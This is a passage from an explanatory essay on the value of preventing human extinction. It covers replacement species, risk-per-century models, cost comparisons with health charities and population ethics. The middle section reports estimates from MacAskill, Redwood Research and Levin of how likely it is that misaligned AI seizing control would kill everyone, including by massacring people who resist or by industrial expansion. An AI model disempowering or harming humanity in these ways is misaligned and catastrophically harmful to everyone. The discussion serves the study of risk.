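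Other readings of the same history give much longer waits. *Extinction of the human species* counts five mass extinctions in the last 500 million years. As far as anyone knows, a species that builds telescopes evolved after only one of them, so one could take 500 million years as the average wait. A more pessimistic estimate would be the four and a half billion years from the Earth's formation to the present. That is probably too long, since an asteroid would leave plenty of complex life alive.

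The deadline is uncertain too. Ord told Big Think that the Earth probably has only about 500 million years left before it becomes too hot for complex life, half as long as Grilo assumes. Putting these figures into Grilo's formula gives very different chances that no replacement evolves in time.

| Average wait for an intelligent species | Earth habitable for 1 billion years | Earth habitable for 500 million years |
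|---|---|---|
| 132 million years (Grilo) | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 500 million years | 14% | 37% |
| 4.5 billion years | 80% | 89% |

The figure of 0.0513% is therefore much too precise. Ord accepts that evolution provides some safety net, but calls it "a much smaller chance than people imagine". The evidence does not settle the matter, and any chance of replacement between 10% and 95% seems defensible.

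Grilo rightly adds that the more species close to humanity's evolutionary path die out too, the lower the chance that anything similar to humanity evolves again. A virus that killed only people would leave a better chance of this than an asteroid would, because chimpanzees, monkeys and all other species would survive.

Even if his figure were correct, extinction would still be an immense loss because of the wait for a replacement. If humanity would otherwise have lived on Earth for the whole billion years, an average gap of 132 million years would remove about 13% of that time, over 250 times the 0.05% chance that no replacement comes at all. At ten billion people per century, that gap amounts to 13 quadrillion lives, over 100 times as many as in Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of the whole human future. Such an extinction might still not be an existential catastrophe by Greaves's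 definition, since 13% may not count as a large fraction of the future's expected value.

The gap of 132 million years would matter much less if civilisation spread into space and lasted for trillions of years, because it would be a tiny part of the total. It would matter more if humanity would otherwise have lasted only a million years. The new species could just as well have evolved after humanity had lived out those million years, so it would do little to make up for their loss.

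### Civilisations from elsewhere

Tarsney lists two ways beings from other planets could take humanity's place after extinction. Intelligent life might evolve elsewhere in the part of the universe that travellers from Earth could reach, or an expanding civilisation might arrive from outside that region. Either event would end, at least on average, the difference that saving humanity had made.

An alien civilisation would reduce the loss from human extinction only if it existed, lived well, and used planets or energy that humans would otherwise have used. Aliens who stay on their own distant world would be there whether or not humanity survived, so they would not reduce the loss. If humanity would never have left the Earth, aliens would reduce the loss only if they settled here.

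They could matter more if humanity would have settled other stars, where most of its possible future lies. In scenarios without digital minds, Greaves and MacAskill estimate about 10¹⁴ future lives if civilisation stays on Earth and 10³⁶ if it spreads across the Milky Way. If another civilisation would have filled the galaxy in humanity's absence, and its members' lives were as good as ours, most of the loss in the second case would disappear. But a civilisation able to do that would also have competed with humanity for the same stars, so its existence lowers A as well as raising H.

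Nobody has found any sign of alien civilisations, and the chance that they exist is mostly guesswork. We would need strong evidence that one would take over humanity's share of space to be confident that extinction would lose little. Even with a 99% chance of a perfect replacement, the expected loss in the Milky Way scenario would be 10³⁴ lives.

### Would an AI takeover leave anyone alive?

AI could also replace humanity, in which case the successor would have caused the extinction. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, notes that humanity is fairly resilient even to shocks that kill the vast majority of people. But an AI system that found people in its way might hunt down the survivors, so many longtermists regard AI as by far the most likely cause of extinction.

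In her essay, published on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2026, she asks why longtermists now worry more about other dangers from AI, such as a small group of people using it to seize extreme power. She finds this puzzling because the effects of most attempts to change the distant future fade within years or centuries, whereas human extinction seems a clear case of a lasting change. If people prevent it in the next decade, the effect could continue indefinitely.

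Hutchinson has doubts about her own argument. Dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died, but AI might let a dictator live for ever. And preventing human extinction might only delay it by a few decades. She suspects she has been treating extinction as fully permanent and political change as hardly permanent, when permanence is a matter of degree in both cases. She concludes that she should prioritize risks other than extinction somewhat more than she used to.

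Will MacAskill replied that preventing an AI takeover is not really about preventing extinction in the sense that matters here. He thinks that the human species survives in most cases where AI disempowers humanity, and that AI spreads through space in essentially all such cases. There will be a long future either way, so the question is who guides it. Even if a pandemic killed everyone, he thinks another species capable of advanced technology would probably evolve. He therefore sees an under 1% chance that an event by 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He sees an over 50% chance that an event by 2100 meaningfully changes the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation, though the chance is lower if the change has to be predictable.

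Other readers objected, including Tristan Katz, who finds the arguments that disempowerment would probably end in extinction quite compelling. He asked whether "most" meant most imaginable cases or the most likely ones. MacAskill answered that he meant probability. If AI disempowers humanity, he puts the chance that the human species survives past 2100 at over 50%, and perhaps 80% or more.

His reason is that keeping people alive takes very few resources. By his estimate, the whole of current civilisation needs about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, and a much smaller population would preserve the species. An AI system that seeks power need not kill everyone to get it. Some people could survive if even a few AI systems cared slightly about people, had made promises to some of them, or wanted to study them.

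In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reaches a similar but less optimistic conclusion, in more detail. It guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a 25% chance of killing everyone, and would kill about half of all people on average. It worries mainly that AI systems would expand industry until they boiled the oceans or took the planet apart. Sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and would use less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach.

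Redwood Research estimates a chance of about 85% that AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. After allowing for cases where a slight motive would not be enough, such as when several AI systems are racing each other and any that delayed would fall too far behind, it puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at about 15%. It adds 4% for AI systems that actively want to kill people and about 5% for killing during the takeover itself, for a total of roughly a quarter.

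A reader who replied to Redwood Research accepts that a little concern for people could save them, but puts the chance of AI systems having any at no more than 10% to 15%. He argues that developers would have to get a great deal right to train a system to care about people for their own sake, and that if they had, there would probably have been no takeover. A system with half-learned goals might prefer crude simulations of people who praise it all day to real people. Since Redwood Research agrees that everyone would die if a dominant AI had no motive to keep people alive, the reader's estimate implies extinction in at least 85% of takeovers.

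Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, objects that people would resist desperately if the oceans were about to boil, and that an AI system that cared too little to stop might exterminate them to remove the threat. Armies, hospitals and power grids protect most people while they still function, but once they fail there may be little to prevent a massacre. He also doubts that a rogue system would calmly calculate how little it would take to keep people alive, since today's systems often defy their users because they have lapsed into something like a delusion.

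Levin expects about 89% of people to die if AI takes over. Overall, he gives a 29% chance to extinction or a few people living in zoo-like conditions, 8% to AI killing between 1% and 99% of humanity, and 63% to it killing fewer than 1%. If AI takes over in the first two cases but not the third, these figures fit his 89%, and nearly four-fifths of takeovers end in extinction or a zoo. MacAskill would count the zoo as survival of the species, so he and Levin differ partly because they are counting different things. Even so, the human future would be almost as limited in a zoo as after extinction.

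Both sides agree that sparing humanity would take few resources. They disagree about whether a system that had just taken over the world would want to, and no experiment on present systems comes close to answering that. MacAskill's 80% and a figure well below 50% are both reasonable guesses.

### Would AI systems replace what humanity lost?

An AI that killed everyone would count as a replacement for humanity only if it could run power stations and build computers without human help, and if worthwhile lives followed. Those lives need not be the AI's own. Greaves notes that a takeover by AI without feelings might not be a catastrophe if the AI then created large numbers of other beings with high well-being. Greaves and MacAskill add that the leading theories in the philosophy of mind support the view that a computer could be conscious, though this leaves open whether digital lives would be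 good.

Grilo guesses that if advanced AI ends humanity, people will very probably have suitable successors, either AI systems or some combination of AI and humans. He also accepts that a malevolent AI would leave other species almost no chance of controlling the future. An AI system that outlasted humanity could therefore prevent a later species from taking our place. If that system felt nothing and created no beings that did, the loss would be greater than from an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, after which another species could still evolve to take over.

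MacAskill's figure of under 1% does not measure this loss. His wording might count an AI civilisation as having spread from Earth to the stars even if it filled the galaxy with factories and nobody was there to enjoy it. Someone can accept his figure and still think that AI has a 10% chance of destroying nearly everything of value.

In the discussion of Hutchinson's essay, a reader called Jari questioned whether the 1% allows for mirror life arriving before advanced AI. Mirror life means organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, and they might evade the natural defences of people, animals and plants. Such organisms could kill humanity and many of the species that might have replaced it. Jari also pointed out that technologies invented in the next 75 years could make it much easier to destroy the world.

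The chance of permanent failure is the chance of extinction multiplied by the chance that nothing replaces humanity. Suppose there is a 3% chance that something other than AI kills everyone by 2100. If another species has a 70% chance of evolving and reaching the stars, the chance of permanent failure is 0.9%, just under MacAskill's limit. If that species has a 30% chance, the result is 2.1%. MacAskill's figure therefore requires either a low risk of extinction or a high chance that another species would replace humanity. Ord is much less confident than MacAskill that one would.

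Two other replies to Hutchinson concern how long the benefit of avoiding extinction would last. Ben Millwood points out that if the risk stays high, preventing extinction now only delays it. Grilo compares preventing extinction to campaigning for a ban on battery cages in the European Union. The ban might last for ever, but if it was coming anyway, the campaign only brought it forward by perhaps three to ten years. If extinction is not coming anyway, however, avoiding one catastrophe could be worth far more than a few extra years.

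### The claim that few people dispute

Hutchinson and MacAskill disagree about what would follow a takeover, and Grilo and Schwitzgebel doubt that human extinction would be as great a loss as longtermists think. But none of them denies that if all human beings died without descendants, the human future would be over. This is the link between extinction and the loss of future human flourishing that is rarely disputed.

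We can be nearly as confident that no other animal on Earth will build a civilisation within the next thousand years, and probably none will within the next hundred thousand. Over that time, only AI or alien visitors could take humanity's place, and such visitors are very improbable. We can be much less confident that nothing of comparable worth would ever replace humanity, because that depends on how often intelligence evolves, who else lives in the universe, and what AI systems would want and feel.

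Someone who wants human beings in particular to go on, with their languages, families and unfinished projects, needs only the first claim. Someone who would be equally glad to see any other beings flourish has to estimate r and w to judge how bad extinction would be, and there is very little evidence about either for an AI takeover.

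## How long humanity would last if one catastrophe were avoided

The value of avoiding one catastrophe depends on how risky the following centuries are, because humanity gets a long future only if it also survives every later danger. Stopping an engineered pandemic in 2040, for example, would not prevent a nuclear war in 2090 or the use of weapons that nobody has invented yet. The screening example earlier assumed that survivors could expect another 20 centuries. If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, they can expect only four.

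### The same risk in every century

Ord and Thomas Adamczewski devised a simple model of this problem. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) used it to argue that people who think extinction is likely have less reason to prevent it than they suppose. He develops the argument further in *High risk, low reward*.

In the model, each century that humanity completes is worth the same amount, v. Each century also carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of completing this century is 1 − r, the chance of completing the next one too is (1 − r)², and so on. The value of the future is therefore

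S = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Multiplying S by (1 − r) gives the same series without its first term. So S − (1 − r)S = v(1 − r), which simplifies to

S = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4 centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and later centuries stay as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survivors get this century, worth v, plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The gain is

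f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of cutting the risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is. If the risk is higher, the same proportional cut removes more of it, but the future that the cut secures is shorter by the same factor.

A programme that removes a tenth of this century's risk gains a tenth of a century on average, whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20%, the programme lowers it to 18%, which adds a 2% chance of getting 5 centuries. If the risk is 0.1%, it falls to 0.09%, which adds a 0.01% chance of getting 1,000 centuries. If 10 billion people live in each century, the gain is 1 billion lives. Removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century on average.

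Lowering the risk by a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 50 years if the risk is 0.2%, but only six months if it is 20%.

Prevention can still be a good use of money. Greaves and MacAskill guess that $100 spent on AI safety lowers the risk by 1 in a trillion. If the risk is 20% in every century, that saves 0.05 lives on average. This is twice as many as $100 spent on bednets would save, but far fewer than the trillion it would save if there were 10²⁴ future people. Thorstad accepts that prevention may be quite valuable, but denies that it is astronomically valuable if the risk is high and stays high.

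### Why the other dangers matter

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, shows how much a well-known estimate of the value of biosecurity depends on the other dangers. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that $250 billion would cut the risk of extinction from pandemics by 1%, and that without such an extinction Earth would have a population of 10 billion for a million years. On their highest estimate of the risk, 2% per century, saving a year of life would cost 12.5 cents.

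If other dangers bring the total risk to 20% per century, the cost rises to $50, still assuming that the spending keeps reducing pandemic risk for a million years. If the spending works only in this century, the cost is $250, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. The same formula gives $25 if pandemics are the only danger, so the pandemic programme would be ten times better value if others eliminated the remaining dangers.

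Thorstad similarly objects that a small reduction in extinction risk over the whole future can require an enormous reduction in each century. Bostrom claims that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, assuming that a billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years. But for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the average risk would have to be below about 2 in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

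### Centuries that keep getting better

Later centuries may be worth more than this one because more people may be alive or people may live better. Thorstad considers futures in which the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, or to the square or cube of that number. Cubic growth might occur if people spread into space in every direction at a steady speed. He calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk as a multiple of the present century's value.

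| How value grows | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth makes prevention more valuable at every level of risk, but the increase is far larger when risk is low. With cubic growth, prevention is worth over a billion times as much at a risk of 0.02% as at 20%.

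Exponential growth in value can outweigh any constant risk. If the risk is 20% per century, total expected value is infinite when value grows by at least 25% per century, or only about 0.2% a year. But the growth would have to continue forever, and Thorstad points out that if income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries, so nobody should expect such growth to last.

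An action might also reduce the risk in every later century. If it cuts the risk per century, r, by a fraction f, its value is f/(1 − f) × v/r, where v is the value of one century. This has no upper limit, since removing all risk for ever would be infinitely valuable. But if the risk is 20%, cutting it by a tenth in every century is worth only five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries. It is also hard to think of anything people could do now that would still reduce risk in a million years.

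### A dangerous period that ends

Many people who think the risk is high, including Ord, also think it is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations that invent technology powerful enough to destroy them, and then either learn to control it or die out. He called this stage the "time of perils".

Suppose the danger lasts for N centuries, counting this one, after which the risk falls for good. To reach safety, humanity has to survive this century and then the other N − 1. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by f × r, so it raises the chance of reaching safety by

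f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1)

Multiplying this by the value of the safe future gives most of the gain. The rest comes from the dangerous centuries and is at most f × v.

If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk raises the chance of reaching safety by 1.6 percentage points. The safe future is worth 999 centuries, so the gain is about 16 centuries, 160 times what it would be if the risk stayed at 20%. Thorstad calculates the gain from the same reduction in other cases, all with a 20% risk per century during the dangerous period.

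| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger ends after the weekend, she should do almost anything to survive until Monday. If it lasts all year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

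A high present risk can therefore strengthen the case for prevention, but only if the danger will soon end. If the danger lasts two centuries, a given proportional cut in the risk raises the chance of reaching safety most when the risk is 50% per century. If the danger lasts ten centuries, the cut helps most when the risk is 10% per century, and the case for prevention weakens as the risk rises above that.

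### What could make later centuries safe

The risk has to fall two-hundredfold to get from 20% to 0.1%, and technology will probably keep becoming more powerful in the meantime. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall and finds none convincing.

Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, by which he means more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad replies that these changes would help but not nearly enough. If a country with 5% of the world's people acted for everyone instead of only for its own citizens, it would protect twenty times as many people, so preventing extinction would become at most twenty times as important to it. For India and China, which each have over 15% of the world's people, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Thorstad also doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

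Leopold Aschenbrenner argues from economics that as people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, the risk may rise for centuries but eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but he has several doubts. Consumption drives the risk in the model, whereas the risks that worry pessimists most come from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth may also be able to push one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country has a reason to let others pay.

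The third proposal is to settle other planets. This would protect humanity well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are unlikely to strike two planets at once. But Ord estimates the total natural risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risk, most of which he attributes to AI and engineered pandemics. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could defeat an AI system able to take over the Earth, or that people who released a deadly virus on Earth would be unable to get it to Mars. Settlements around other stars might have years of warning, but humanity probably won't be able to build them for millennia. If existential risk is 20% per century, humanity has about a 1% chance of lasting another two thousand years.

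Matthew Rendall replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that only a few settlements would need to survive. He argues that some groups would leave Earth to get away from everyone else, and might cut off communication to protect themselves from hostile AI or dangerous ideas. Readers answered that a hostile AI could send weapons instead of messages, and that settlements elsewhere in the solar system would be fragile and might depend on supplies from Earth. One argued that more colonies would mean more places where someone could invent a weapon that destroys them all. Rendall thinks that an attacker would need strange motives to hunt down isolated settlements, and that distance would favour the defenders.

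How well settlements protect humanity depends on how many dangers they share. Suppose there are ten, each with a 20% chance of dying out in a given century. If these risks are independent, the chance that all ten die out in the same century is about 1 in 10 million. But if there is also a 1% risk per century of a disaster that kills everyone, the total risk stays above 1% however many settlements people build, and the future is worth at most 99 centuries. Rendall makes it plausible that some settlements would escape some disasters, but not that the shared risk would be as low as 0.1%.

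Thorstad's paper leaves out the possibility that AI will end the danger, for example by giving control of the world to a single body able to manage every other risk. That is a large omission, since many pessimists expect AI to cause most of the risk. In a second post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall adds that people may face the risk from advanced AI only once. The threat of nuclear war returns every year that the weapons exist, but if humanity survives the arrival of superintelligent machines, much of the danger from AI may be over. A system powerful enough to keep the peace could also be the permanent dictatorship that longtermists fear, so safety from extinction would not guarantee a good future.

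### A million dollars for health or for survival

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Good public health programmes would save about 333 lives, which he counts as 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending the money on preventing extinction would, by his deliberately low estimate, raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. For this option, he counts only benefits that come after those thousand years.

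Those benefits last until the first nullifying event, such as a later extinction or the arrival of a replacement for humanity. If such events happen at an average yearly rate of r, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). The expected benefit is

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × the sum, over all later years, of (value of that year × e^(−rt))

In Tarsney's steady state model, humanity stays on Earth and has 6 billion years of healthy life each year, for up to 500 million years. Multiplying this annual figure by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ gives 0.00012 healthy years for every year the benefit lasts. To match the health programmes, the benefit would have to last about 83 million years on average, so r has to be below about 1 in 83 million per year. Tarsney considers this requirement extremely demanding, since another intelligent species might well evolve sooner.

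In his cubic growth model, people start settling other stars a thousand years from now, travelling at an average of a tenth of the speed of light. Each star supports 300 million people. The number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time, but more slowly once people have filled the Milky Way. In this model, preventing extinction is worth more than the health programmes if r is below 0.000135 per year, or about 1.3% per century. The table gives the value of preventing extinction as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

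| Yearly rate of nullifying events | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

These thresholds depend heavily on the other inputs. Suppose the $1 million raises the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion, and life on Earth becomes 100 times as valuable as it is now. Then the benefit has to last only 167 years for prevention to be the better use of the money, even if nobody leaves the Earth, so r can be as high as 0.006 per year, or about 45% per century. But according to a Forum summary of Thorstad's work, the limit in the cubic model falls from about 1.3% per century to 0.145% if settlers take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on.

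If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 per year, nearly all the benefit in the cubic model comes within the next one or two million years. Tarsney concludes that longtermists may have good reason to think in thousands or millions of years, but less reason to think in billions.

### Averaging over different rates

Nobody knows the true annual risk of extinction, and this uncertainty strengthens the case for prevention. The *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* assumed a risk of 0.1% per year, which gives humanity a less than 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the true figure is at least ten times lower, and at 0.01% per year the chance of surviving that long is 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally likely should put the chance at about 18%, the average of the two results. Averaging the rates first would give only 0.4%. Over longer periods,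 the estimate depends more on the lowest rate considered plausible.

Tarsney applies the same idea to his own models. He thinks it would be overconfident to give less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity will settle the stars if it survives the next thousand years. He also thinks it would be overconfident to give less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that, if humanity does settle them, nullifying events will happen no more than once in a million years on average. Multiplying these chances gives a 1 in a million chance that preventing extinction is worth 47 million times as much as the health programmes, so on average it is worth at least 47 times as much.

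Rendall thinks Thorstad neglects this kind of uncertainty, and a reader of his second post makes the same criticism of both Thorstad and Schwitzgebel. Rendall suggests a 5% to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the risk falls from 20% to 0.1% after two centuries, and a 95% chance that it stays at 20%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 0.05 × 16 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.9 centuries. That is about nine times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to stay at 20%.

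This is a good reply to anyone who treats a constant 20% risk as settled. Thorstad shows that the arguments for a safer future are inconclusive, though inconclusive arguments can still justify giving that future a 5% chance. But the size of the effect depends on the 5% figure, which Rendall calls his subjective judgement. When a reader asked why he had not chosen 0.5% or 50%, he said he was fairly confident that 0.5% was too low. At 0.5%, the same programme would be worth less than 0.2 centuries.

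### Acting on tiny probabilities

Troublingly, nearly all of the expected benefit in Tarsney's average depends on a very unlikely outcome. On his cautious figures, the $1 million has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making the difference between extinction and survival, and there is then only a 1 in a million chance that the future is of the kind that makes prevention so valuable. Together, these give a chance of 1 in 50 billion billion. Spending the $1 million on the health programmes instead would save about 333 people.

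Anyone who always maximises expected value has to choose a chance of a large enough prize, however small the chance, over saving any number of lives for certain. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Many people think expected value is a bad guide in such cases, but there is no agreed rule to replace it.

Tarsney suggests measuring how much a choice depends on unlikely outcomes by ignoring more and more of the best and worst possibilities until the other option wins. On pessimistic assumptions, ignoring chances of around 10⁻¹⁸ may be enough to favour the health programmes. But if the $1 million raises the chance of survival by 1 in 10 million, and a vast and stable civilisation is more likely than not if humanity survives, one would have to ignore chances as large as 1 in 100 million. That is still only a tenth of one voter's chance of deciding an election with ten million voters.

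The two small probabilities in this calculation are small for different reasons. The chance that the money makes a difference is tiny partly because $1 million is a tiny share of what the world could spend. If thousands of donors each gave that much, their combined chance would be thousands of times larger, just as a million voters can decide an election when one voter almost certainly can't. But spending more on prevention would not make space settlement more likely to be feasible. Someone who is happy to vote may therefore still refuse to spend public money for the sake of a future they think has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible.

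Tarsney thinks that even people who distrust tiny probabilities should probably choose prevention in his example. He argues that we are already so unsure how much good and bad the universe contains that choosing prevention may raise the chance of the total value exceeding any given level. He admits that other reasonable estimates could reverse this conclusion.

### Does a greater danger make people do less about it?

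A high risk of extinction could also change how people behave. Growiec and Prettner argue in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) that the greater the threat, the weaker the incentive to prevent it. People who might die before they can enjoy something prefer to have it sooner. If they care about their children, their own death matters less to this choice because the children can enjoy it instead, but extinction would leave no children to do so.

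In Growiec and Prettner's model, each person has a yearly chance m of dying from ordinary causes, and humanity has a yearly chance M of dying out. A selfish person multiplies the value of a benefit by (1 − m)(1 − M) for each year of delay. A family that cares as much about its descendants as about itself, and stays the same size, multiplies it by 1 − M. If such a family comes to believe that the yearly risk of extinction is 1% instead of 0.1%, the weight it gives to a benefit fifty years away falls from 95% to 61%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who recognise the danger will become more impatient and invest less in the future, including in preventing extinction, and that this makes extinction more likely.

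They allow one exception, for people who believe a particular measure would lower the risk. This is a large exception, since nobody would pay for a safeguard they expected to fail. In Thorstad's simple model, a safeguard that removes a tenth of this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is 1% or 20%. The paradox is more convincing for investments that take decades to have an effect, such as training young scientists.

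Growiec and Prettner offer their result as one explanation for why the world spends so little on preventing extinction. But they also say that governments currently behave as if the risk were almost zero, and a risk that governments ignore cannot make them impatient.

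## Whether the lost future would be good, and for whom it is a loss

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is clearly the best of these and the war that kills everyone is the worst. Parfit expected most people to say that the bigger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought it was between the two wars.

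A war that killed 99% of today's eight billion people would kill 7.92 billion, and killing the rest would add only 80 million deaths. So Parfit can be right only if something besides the number of deaths makes the last 1% matter so much. The obvious candidate is the future that the survivors and their descendants would have had. How bad it would be to lose that future depends on whether it is a loss when people are never born, and whether their lives would have been good.

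### How people answer Parfit's question

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked members of the public to make a version of this comparison. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and 99% with 80%, to make recovery more believable. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and the death of everyone last then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

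The researchers randomly divided 1,251 people in Britain into five groups. The first group read the plain version. The second read about zebras dying instead of people, and the third about a catastrophe that made people sterile instead of killing them. The fourth read a reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future. The fifth read that humanity, unless it died out, would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or sadness. The researchers repeated all five versions with 855 Americans. They also gave two of the versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who called reducing existential risk their most important cause.

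The table shows how many agreed with Parfit that the greater difference is between most people dying and everyone dying. One version asked instead about zebras dying, and another about people becoming sterile.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
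| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

As Parfit expected, few members of the public agreed with him on the plain version of the question. The new wording should have made it easier to agree, because killing everyone adds 20% of the population to the death toll, compared with 1% in his version.

Answers changed most when people read that humanity would have a wonderful future. This is a reasonable response to new information, since extinction is a greater loss if the future would have been better. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, respondents on average expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future judged extinction to be worse.

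Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and tend to neglect the long-term consequences. The zebra and sterility versions support the point about victims, though the effect of sterility in the American sample was not statistically clear. The reminder is weaker evidence, because some participants may have taken it as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. Even with the reminder, half of the British group and most of the Americans disagreed with Parfit. The percentages exclude people who ranked the outcomes differently, including a third of the Oxford students who read the plain version.

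In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked whether it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next hundred years. About two-thirds of their American participants and 70% of their Chinese participants said yes. Between 6% and 10% said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither. The most common reasons for calling it bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die. The samples were small, with 143 people in China, but participants in the two countries gave very similar answers.

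### Is it a loss if people are never born?

Philosophers disagree about whether losing the future would be bad, even when they agree on all the facts. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts their positions into equivalence views, further-loss views and pro-extinctionist views. Roughly, people with an equivalence view think extinction is bad only because of how it happens, for instance because people die in pain. Those with a further-loss view think the absence of people afterwards also matters, and pro-extinctionists think a world without people would be better.

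To see how the theories differ, suppose that 100 billion more people will be born if humanity survives. Of these, 99 billion will have good lives, each worth 10 units of well-being. The other 1 billion will have lives so miserable that it would have been better never to live them, each worth −50 units.

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of well-being. The future above is worth 940 billion units (99 × 10 − 50), and extinction loses all of it. The strongest argument for this view is its simple explanation of Parfit's judgement. If one more good life makes the world better, billions more make it better still, and only a catastrophe with no survivors would prevent all of those lives.

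The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, so it implies that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and it is the main difficulty for the view. For example, ten billion people with 100 units of well-being each have one trillion units in total, while two trillion people with 1 unit each have two trillion.

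Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, argues that this puzzle may bear directly on extinction. Populations of wild land vertebrates shrank by an average of 28% over forty years. If the lives of wild animals are barely worth living, humanity may be replacing an enormous population whose members have little well-being with a smaller one whose members have much more. The total view might then favour the larger animal population, and so human extinction. Mogensen claims only that someone who holds the total view has to make this comparison, not that it would favour extinction.

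One way to avoid the repugnant conclusion is to say that no amount of simple pleasure can equal higher goods such as friendship or understanding. But then no number of slightly miserable lives could outweigh the higher goods in one excellent human life either, which many people will find just as hard to accept.

Another way is to count a life as an improvement only if its well-being exceeds some critical level. If the level is 2 units, each good life in the example adds 8 and each miserable life subtracts 52, for a total of 740 billion. If the level is 10, the good lives add nothing and the total is −60 billion, so extinction would be better. The critical level therefore has to be high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, but low enough that most ordinary lives don't count as making things worse. Mogensen points out that most animals would probably fall below it, so on this theory the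 disappearance of nearly all wildlife would be an improvement.

### Does a loss need someone to lose?

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. None of the 100 billion people in the example will exist if humanity dies out, so their absence is not worse for anyone. The strongest argument for the view is that someone who dies at 30 loses the years she would have had, but when a person is never conceived, there is nobody who misses out on life.

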